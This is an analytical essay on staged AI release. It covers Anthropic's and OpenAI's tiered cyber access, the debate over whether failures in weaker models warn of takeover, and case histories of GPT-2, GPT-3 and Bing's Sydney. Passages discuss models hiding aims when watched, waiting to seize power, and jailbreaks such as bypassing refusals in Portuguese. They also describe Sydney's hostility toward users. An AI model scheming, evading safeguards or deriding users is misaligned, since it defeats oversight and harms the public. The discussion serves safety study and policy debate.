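On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the system passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so it could find attacks spread across many requests.

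A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that it was releasing Fable 5 then because it felt more confident in its guardrails. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

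Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

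The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted more false alarms in ordinary coding as a result. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

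If Anthropic is right, the Amazon researchers got only as far as the safety margin, which would be a modest success for the safeguards. But months of work and thousands of hours of red-teaming had not settled in advance what would count as a failure, and the government and the company disagreed about it within days. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases.

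Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other features, and Anthropic would probably give the Amazon finding that score.

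This makes sense for a single release, since blocking something that every other model offers protects nobody. But the baseline changes over time. In Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. If all developers judge jailbreaks this way, each company's release makes the next company's failures look less serious, even when the public faces more dangerous models overall.

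Public use led to a measurable improvement in the biology safeguards. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms, but Anthropic still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A developer that starts too strict and loosens later mostly makes mistakes that annoy people, which is a much better way to learn than starting too lenient.

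Fable 5.1 followed in September. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for Specialized Access, but Glasswing members move to that level automatically.

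The programme covers both Mythos 5.1 and the newer Opus 5.5, which Anthropic calls its most capable cyber model yet. Six months earlier, Opus was the weaker line, and Anthropic could use it to test safeguards for Mythos. Now an Opus model that anyone can use has the strongest hacking skills, and only the safeguards and the user's level of access keep those skills from the public. Anthropic can still test new safeguards on older models, but its models no longer divide clearly into a safe line and a dangerous one.

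### How OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI introduced tiers for GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for developers to offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would delay GPT-5.6's full public launch and limit access to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, it had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities.

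OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a broader release within weeks, and said such government oversight should not become permanent. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like the government "picking the customers". The framework was voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to it because the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

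OpenAI's own threshold determined the terms of GPT-6 Astra's release. On 1 September, the company rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, after warning in August that it might do so. In testing, Astra had found two zero-day vulnerabilities and combined them into one attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model.

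OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also flag ordinary users' legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. A false alarm in the middle of a long job could waste hours of work.

The Critical level is also supposed to stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause some training related to Astra and later versions, but it said this was in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. In September, Altman said Astra had finished training some time before. So the threshold seems to have affected Astra's release more than its development. A threshold can only stop a dangerous model from being built if the developer measures the model's abilities early enough.

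Safeguards in the public product also don't restrict a model that is run without them. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and later concluded from retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

### Objections

Vetted users differ from the public, so they may not reveal the failures that matter. A bank's security team, for example, won't try to trick a model into writing ransomware. Anthropic's plan partly addresses this, because Glasswing partners tested the dangerous abilities while Opus users tested the safeguards. But before Fable 5, Anthropic could test those safeguards on a model with Mythos-level abilities only with hired or volunteer attackers, not with a large group of ordinary users.

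Those attackers cannot match the public for effort. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If one in a thousand of 100 million users spent two minutes trying to get round the classifiers, they would spend more than 3,300 hours in total, over three times the hours that Anthropic cited for its bug bounty. Expert red-teamers are far more skilled, so the hours are not directly comparable, but the public will also try things that would not occur to an expert. A tiered release therefore delays the real test of the safeguards and makes any failures less harmful, but does not replace that test.

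Another objection is that tiers leave most defenders out. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 partners, so at best around one in a thousand of those likely to need the tools had access. OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

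Supporters reply that a few well-chosen partners can protect many others. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Other defenders can still use publicly available models to find many of the flaws in their own code. But this is little help to a hospital that runs old custom software, which no Glasswing partner maintains and no update will fix. Tiers work best when many organizations use the same vulnerable software and install patches quickly.

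The hardest problem is who decides which organizations get early access. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, and several sell competing products. A company with early access can secure its software before its rivals do. OpenAI did not publish the names of its GPT-5.6 partners, so outsiders could not judge its choices. When governments take part, access can also depend on nationality, as it did under the order against Anthropic, even though software flaws affect people everywhere.

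If access is limited, someone has to choose who gets it, but releasing everything to everyone would give criminals the same tools. Anthropic now lists some of the reasons it may reject an applicant, including that it can't verify who the applicant is, that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access, or that the work mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This is fairer than a private list of partners, but Anthropic still makes the decision and can withdraw access later.

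The company has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June executive order did not create such a process. After the suspension ended, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

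## The case that early releases cannot teach what matters most

OpenAI's and Anthropic's strategies both depend on mistakes that people can survive and correct. Critics answer that the worst failure of a very powerful AI would leave nobody able to correct it. Some also doubt that developers would see smaller failures first. Others object to staged deployment even if it works, because the people who bear the risk never agreed to it.

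### Some failures allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the one-attempt argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made it again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers will at some point build an AI that could kill everyone, or take control for good, if it tried.
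2. If that AI is misaligned, nobody will get to correct the mistake.
3. Until then, developers can test their methods only on AIs that could not succeed.
4. An AI that could succeed is in a different situation, and methods that worked on weaker ones may fail on it.
5. So a run of successful releases cannot show that the methods will work when they have to.

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can teach developers all sorts of things, but he objects that developers can't check the one result that matters until everyone's life depends on it. He wrote that he would accept even a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved, since he expects that people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

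The book's online supplement, reproduced in the comments on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), illustrates this with a hypothetical co-worker called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army.

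In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky often moved from that to a much stronger claim, that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano pointed out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to experiment on. He also saw no reason to expect a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

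People sometimes get hard things right the first time. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) gives the example of the moon landing, which engineers prepared for by practising in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one. Whether early releases can provide such practice depends on whether deploying a weaker AI is similar enough to deploying a stronger one.

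Barak, an alignment researcher, expects a long series of AI systems, each a little more capable and trusted than the last. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and perhaps another becomes mayor of a town. For disaster to come as a surprise, every system would have to seem perfectly helpful until one gained power over the whole world. Barak thinks it far more likely that people would see increasingly large failures along the way. If things still ended badly, he wrote, it would be because we "had many shots and missed them all".

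Yudkowsky replied in the comments that continuous progress does not remove the difference between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". He is right that a small increase in an AI's ability can greatly change what it is able to get away with. Barak's point is that the many small increases before that one give people time to notice the danger. Who is right depends on whether people can detect the warning signs in those earlier models.

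The problem is also larger than the word "first" suggests, because developers get no retry with any later model that has the power to take over. If their methods had a 95% chance of keeping each of ten such models safe, and the chances were independent, all ten would stay safe only about 60% of the time. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, though, since an early success should improve the odds of later ones if aligned AIs help with alignment research, as Christiano expects.

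Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, attacked a different part of the argument. She wrote that humanity gets only one shot if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this assumption. That overstates what their argument needs, which is only that today's AIs don't teach us enough.

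Collier made a better objection later, in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review. She denied that an AI becomes able to take over the world at some fixed level of intelligence. An AI might surpass human experts and still fail, because work such as biological engineering may need slow experiments in the real world. Its success also depends on how people and other AIs respond. There could be a wide range of abilities at which AIs are dangerous enough for people to learn serious lessons from them but too weak to take over. The length of that period matters a great deal. One commenter on *The Problem*, another statement of the pessimistic case, gave a personal estimate that three years of work with near-human AIs would make a takeover seem about three times less likely. Critics who ignore such a period leave out much of the purpose of staged deployment.

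### Trial and error needs visible errors

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that AI safety research should concentrate on cases where engineers can't simply try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive AI if that process works for alignment. But developers can only fix what they see, and a serious problem may arrive too suddenly to fix, be hidden, or be something they never thought to look for. A developer who has fixed every known problem may therefore still not have a safe model.

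Problems can be hidden without anybody lying. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They soon write software that fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have the same trouble as before, and later more.

He says the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards higher ratings. This fixes some of the faults people notice, but it also rewards faults that people consistently overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or trying to deceive anyone. Each round of training removes visible problems and leaves the others, so the developer's measurements show faster improvement than the model is actually making.

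Other problems stay hidden because nobody asks the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, a man asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works perfectly, and he shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb. Now anyone can build such a bomb. A thousand successful tests of the generator as a power source would not have prompted him to ask.

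A developer could ask an AI what to look for, but Wentworth doubts that this would always help. He compares the developer to a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder for the first time. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it will let him see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test the powder, but the test itself could cause an explosion.

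Wentworth's real example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test revealed the damage it did to people, which became clear only after decades of widespread use. OpenAI could fairly cite this as evidence that laboratory tests miss things, but by the time the harm was clear, leaded petrol was everywhere. Selling it in only a few cities at first, and comparing the children there with children elsewhere, might have revealed the harm sooner. A staged release helps with slow harms only if the developer keeps a comparison group and waits long enough, and a yearly release schedule makes waiting difficult.

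Even a developer that sees everything may not know what to aim for. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, you can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because you can count the votes, but you can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Similarly, it is much easier for a developer to measure whether users like a model's advice than whether they would have been better off without it.

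The best answer to Wentworth is that developers can look for problems before they turn up in products. They can deliberately create a model that cheats or deceives, then see whether their methods catch it. They can also keep some tests out of training, so that the model isn't trained to pass them. Customers provide another check, because they notice broken software whether or not it reports an error. This answer works fairly well for hidden problems that someone has imagined, but it does little for unforeseen ones like the problem in the fusion generator example.

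Wentworth's argument also doesn't show that the loop fails completely. He admits that large organisations often hide problems from themselves and that most of them keep going. He replies that they have survived because it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century abilities. So his argument is strongest when combined with Yudkowsky's, because people can usually survive finding a hidden problem late, but not if its first sign is a disaster that kills everyone.

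### Good behaviour from a weak or watched model

A model can behave well for reasons that won't apply to its successor. A weak model may do no harm because it lacks the skill. A stronger one may behave well because it recognises that its developer is watching, which researchers call evaluation awareness when it happens during a test. Good behaviour is evidence of good aims only if a model with bad aims would probably have behaved differently. But a misaligned model that is too weak to gain anything, or clever enough to wait, would behave much like a well-aligned one. Its good record therefore gives the developer little evidence of how a strong, unwatched model would behave.

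Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model would seize power if it could, and the model then behaves perfectly for a year. How much that should reassure the developer depends on how likely a model with such aims would have been to reveal them. If the likelihood was 95%, the developer's estimate should drop to about 1%. But if it was only 5%, the estimate should drop only to about 19%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the year.

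Public use is more likely to expose a model that slips at random than one that misbehaves only when it can win. A model that randomly gave itself away in one conversation in 100,000 would have less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through a million conversations without a slip, though someone would still have to notice the slip. Barak relies on these odds when he says that the Bobs would have to hide their intentions with 100% success while still failing at other tasks. But if a model misbehaves only when it can win, a million conversations in which it can't win are closer to one observation than to a million.

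Yudkowsky argues that if deception is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear after models have begun to deceive. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference to the outcome, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. In his view, then, the problems hidden by deception do not make survival much less likely than deception alone does.

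*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes a comment by Sam Marks, who expects that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. That would give developers some bad liars to learn from. A commenter on Barak's review described how this could still go wrong if models could reliably hide their aims from capability level 5 upwards, but could take over only from level 9. Developers could catch and study schemers below level 5, but would have to hope that what they learned still applied up to level 9. Bad liars may also differ from good ones in ways that matter, just as burglars in prison are not a representative sample of all burglars.

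Barak thinks a model is unlikely to wait through four levels, because it would have to care about nothing except taking over and also identify with models that don't exist yet. A model whose developer plans to replace it has a reason to hurry. If it has a 10% chance of success now, and only a 5% chance that a successor will share its aims and succeed later, waiting is the worse choice. It would probably try and fail, and its failure would be a useful warning. But if its successors were likely to share its aims, waiting would be the better choice. It therefore matters how similar the aims of successive models are, a question that has been rather neglected. The more similar they are, the more developers can learn about one model from another, but the more reason a misaligned model has to wait.

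Christiano offers another reason to expect warnings. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that training weeds out models that hold back. So before an AI can do something astonishing, earlier ones will have done something slightly less astonishing. I find this convincing about abilities but much less so about aims, because a model can consistently do its best work and still intend to use its abilities for something else later.

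### The public did not agree to the experiment

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects on grounds of consent in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023). He argues that companies should not experiment on people without their informed consent, and that releasing a product with known safety problems to learn from it is such an experiment. Since the public never consented, he concludes, developers should first test their models on informed volunteers in a controlled setting and prove them safe.

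Mizrahi compares OpenAI to an imaginary drug company that says it believes in "gradual iterative deployment" and invites people to start taking its drug now to get a feel for a future with stronger ones. No regulator would accept this. A real drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective in several phases of trials on consenting patients. After approval, it may run a fourth phase to study long-term effects in a larger population.

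This fourth phase helps OpenAI's case a little, because it means that even careful trials miss things that only wider use reveals. Drug trials are also a kind of staged release, but a drug company has to convince somebody else before it moves to a wider stage, whereas AI developers mostly convince themselves. Mizrahi's point about the burden of proof is good and doesn't depend on the rest of the comparison.

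The comparison with drug trials also fails in a way that doesn't help developers. A drug company sells the same substance it tested, while an AI developer that relies on lessons from its last model is more like a company that wants to sell a new drug because its old one did well. Applied consistently, the comparison would require new trials for every model.

Drug trials also test a specific dose for a specific disease, while people use a general-purpose model for tax returns, love letters and hacking. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could not cover all of these uses. If Mizrahi's standard means proving every use safe in advance, neither a general-purpose model nor a search engine could meet it.

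The most serious difference between a drug trial and a staged release is who gets hurt. The main risk of a drug falls on the patient who takes it, so the patient's consent does much to justify the trial. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the victims are patients who may never have used the model. Volunteers can't consent for them, and no trial could obtain consent for a risk to everyone alive. A closer comparison would be a factory that wants to test a new chemical by putting it in the river, where the consent of its own workers matters very little.

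Supporters of early release have a reasonable defence for a chatbot that sometimes gets its facts wrong. They can reply that people choose to use ChatGPT and can stop, that most of them find it useful, and that keeping a model back also disadvantages people who weren't asked. The same defence is poor for a model that can attack computer networks, because the people at risk can't opt out.

Unlike the other three arguments, this one could hold even if every lesson carried over perfectly to the next model, because an experiment can be informative and still be unfair. How much weight it deserves still depends on whether developers can find the same faults without public use. A developer has no excuse for using the public if its own staff and a few thousand informed volunteers would find them. But if only public use can reveal them, getting people's consent conflicts with keeping them safe.

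### What the dispute turns on

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Christiano thinks powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. Barak accepts that once AIs run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause an arbitrary amount of damage if they all turned malicious at once. Collier says she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that we all die, but she objects to the claim that we certainly will.

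I think Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but they can still be right that staged deployment isn't enough. If developers' methods had even a one-in-ten chance of failing on the first model able to take over, a good record with weaker models would be a bad reason to build it.

The dispute depends more on whether weaker models resemble stronger ones in the ways that matter, and whether their failures are visible, than on whether progress is gradual. Both sides spend a lot of time on that last question, but although gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn, they can still waste them.

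The evidence about safeguards is mixed. In the comments on the response by Collier's critics, one defender of the book cited its example of methamphetamine recipes. In late 2022, companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for these recipes, but in 2024 users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. The defender took this as a sign that safeguards tend to fail in conditions their makers did not foresee. Collier replied that plenty of safeguards had worked. Users found the weakness after release, which is how OpenAI says the process should work.

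One critic in the comments on Barak's review proposed that developers build more powerful models only after getting failures close to zero on problems that today's models can already handle, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting whole codebases. Another commenter warned that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will see any fall in the rate as progress. Wentworth's example of the executive and his dashboard illustrates the same problem. A low failure rate would be reassuring only if the developer had not trained the model on that measure.

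Two admissions by the optimists seem to me more important than anything the pessimists say. Christiano wrote that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. Barak conceded that people might "explain away" the failures they see. Both think the lessons will be available, but neither promises that developers will act on them.

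A review of the book in Lawfare (2025) found that Yudkowsky and Soares had left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Evidence from past releases can't say much about an overthrow that hasn't happened, but it can say something about the period before. Five factual questions divide the three views of staged deployment:

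1. **Does use reveal what tests miss?** If it rarely does, there is little safety reason to release a model early. If it does, the next thing to ask is whether trusted users or a developer's own staff would have found the same problems.
2. **Does one model predict the next?** OpenAI's strategy needs the answer to be yes. The critics expect prediction to fail when a model becomes able to hide its aims or gains options that earlier models lacked.
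3. **Do fixes carry over?** Anthropic's tiers depend on this most. But a fix could hide a fault in the next model instead of removing it.
4. **Do serious failures wait for public release?** If they happen during training or internal use, then developers can learn from them without involving the public, but limits on public access will not prevent them.
5. **Is there time to act?** A developer has to find the cause of a failure, repair it and check the repair before it or a competitor builds something more dangerous. A lesson that arrives after that is of use mainly to historians.

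## What public use revealed that developers had not expected

Developers often write down what they fear before releasing a model, so others can check later whether they feared the right things. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 in 2019 and for GPT-3 a year later. Microsoft recorded less about what it feared from its Bing chatbot in 2023, but users recorded how the chatbot behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish reports on the criminals, spies and propagandists they catch using their models. A surprise in these records supports public release only if a smaller group of users could not have revealed the same thing.

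### GPT-2 and the misuse that OpenAI did not find

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released only the smallest of the four sizes that month, and released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

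Most of what OpenAI learned in those nine months came from its own tests and its partners' research, neither of which required a public release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran Cornell University's study, first tested articles written by GPT-2, with a person choosing some of the samples. In one group, 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In August, OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

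Kreps and McCain then tested GPT-2 without human help. They gave it the first sentence of a news story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. For each of the three larger sizes, 200 people read one of the stories and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

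The readers were surprisingly forgiving. One noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. But many who spotted errors or missing sources explained them away because the story sounded plausible, and none said they thought a machine had written it.

Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that misuse was possible. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and got fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. They were still planning a survey of whether experts could spot such fakes when OpenAI released the full model. Solaiman later wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

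OpenAI also tested how well software could detect GPT-2's writing. On a set of texts, half written by people and half by GPT-2, a simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. A better detector reached about 95% for the largest, but OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time.

Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of the million posts a website receives. A detector that classifies both human and machine posts correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

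These tests also give early evidence of whether lessons from one model apply to the next, at least when the next is a larger version of the same design. Solaiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two largest models in their biases about gender, race and religion, though the largest handled languages that don't use the Latin alphabet better. Detection carried over less well. A detector trained on a large model's writing also worked on a small model's, but developers have the small model first, and a detector trained on a small model's writing did worse on a large model's.

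Other groups caught up quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. A student in Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

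OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few had explicit plans and most seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, so its own warning may have prompted some of it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and in November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

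This does not show that the delay worked. Nobody released an equally capable model in February without a delay, so there is nothing to compare it with. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, since it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages steadily. Skilled users may also have hidden their misuse. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and it acknowledged that it could not easily monitor such groups.

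OpenAI reported its findings on misuse as it released the full model, so they mostly concerned the smaller versions that people could already download. The delay would have looked wise whatever OpenAI had found, since widespread misuse of the small versions would have been a good reason to hold back the large one. The lack of misuse therefore can't settle Brundage's later dispute with OpenAI over whether the caution was excessive.

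Public release revealed some uses that OpenAI had not listed. In February, OpenAI expected GPT-2 to lead to writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition, but did not mention programming. By July, a former OpenAI intern had built Deep TabNine, which used GPT-2 to complete programmers' code. Deep TabNine was a better indication of how the technology would be used than anything OpenAI found on the forums, since writing code later became one of the most valuable things language models do, and one of the most useful to hackers.

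### GPT-3 and the wrong safeguard

With GPT-3, OpenAI was still mainly looking for disinformation. It also worried that people would write malicious software with Codex, its code-writing model at the time. Over two years, it caught and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) includes examples of users writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

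OpenAI had foreseen some of these problems. In 2019 it listed spam among its concerns about GPT-2, and it said it had anticipated some of the misuse of GPT-3 but had not expected it to be so common. Developers can quickly list many possible harms, but they can't easily predict which ones will take up most of their time. They learn this much more easily from how people use the model.

OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because it feared disinformation, and people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then tested longer outputs in a pilot study with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can draw attention to misleading content that already exists. It could not have learned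 this just by thinking more about long articles, but it also did not need a full public release to learn it.

The standard academic tests were also a poor guide to real misuse. Some measured one narrow problem, such as whether a model associated certain jobs with men, while others grouped very different problems together as toxicity. Some used multiple-choice questions, though people mostly asked GPT-3 to write text. The tests tended to leave out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse.

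OpenAI responded by developing new toxicity measures and classifiers for content that broke its rules, and it used both to clean up the training data for later models. It had been less careful with GPT-3's data because it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, not a product.

It is less clear how common each kind of misuse was. Disinformation may have been rare, or OpenAI may have missed more of it, because a professional propagandist who asks for help with a few paragraphs is harder to catch than someone who sends thousands of similar requests about miracle pills. OpenAI published no breakdown of the cases it had found and said only that it was looking for ways to share statistics. It has since reported many covert influence operations, so its original fear of disinformation seems to have been early rather than wrong.

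GPT-3's release is still the best early evidence that customers reveal things testers miss. Some customers used the model to promote fake cures, which OpenAI's own staff had little reason to do. But OpenAI had only recently removed its waiting list when it published its lessons from the release, so it had learned most of them while it still decided which developers could use the model.

### Bing Chat and the complaint from India

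In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group access to a Bing search chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. Within days, users were sharing conversations in which it became hostile or very strange. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model. The company limited the number of exchanges users could have, and the chatbot began to decline questions about its feelings.

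Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that a user in India had apparently discovered them three months earlier. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after being compared unfavourably with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen.

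Another user on the thread where Gupta complained said he had received similar replies while he had access to the chatbot, from the second week of December to the first week of January, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. In one reply, the chatbot told him that he was wrong, stubborn and human, whereas it was right, rational and a bot.

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature it had started testing in India in late 2020, and said it had used what it learned there in developing the new Bing. Mollman could not independently verify Gupta's screenshots or text, but the replies resembled those Roose and others received. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, links to an archived copy of the thread because the forum has gone offline.

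So a warning was available on Microsoft's own website more than two months before the launch. It is less clear whether anyone there used it. Ben Schmidt, the information designer who spotted the thread, said the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had "no idea what's going on". Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about the exchange. It introduced its limit on conversations only after Roose and others had made the problem famous. If Microsoft had understood the complaint and taken it seriously, it would probably have launched with a similar limit.

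More charitably, Microsoft may have known about the problem but assumed that the new model did not have it, because the trial in India used earlier models. In that case, it underestimated how much one model's behaviour reveals about the next one's.

Scott was partly right, because ordinary people found the problem by using the chatbot in India, outside the laboratory. But that limited trial was enough to find it, and the larger release mostly added publicity. A user in India who complained got a reply from a support representative, but Microsoft changed the product when a New York Times columnist complained. A limited trial only works if somebody with the authority to act reads the complaints. OpenAI had a similar failure in 2025, when it released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o although some testers had felt that something was off.

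Microsoft also had reasons not to wait. ChatGPT had become very popular, and Microsoft saw a chance to take some of the search market from Google. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Waiting a few weeks to investigate one angry forum post would have hurt Microsoft less than the embarrassment that followed, but it may not have seemed that way in January.

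Microsoft had a similar problem in 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after trolls got it to post offensive messages. Scott later said the company had to solve these problems to avoid repeating its mistakes. But Tay was mainly a lesson about malicious users, whereas by Gupta's account, a comparison with another robot was enough to provoke Sydney.

### Old crimes and a new kind of attack

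OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misuse in February 2024 and has since reported disrupting more than 40 networks. It found that people mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to make its work more efficient and error-free. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that others posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. OpenAI could have predicted without a public release that scammers would want to correct their spelling.

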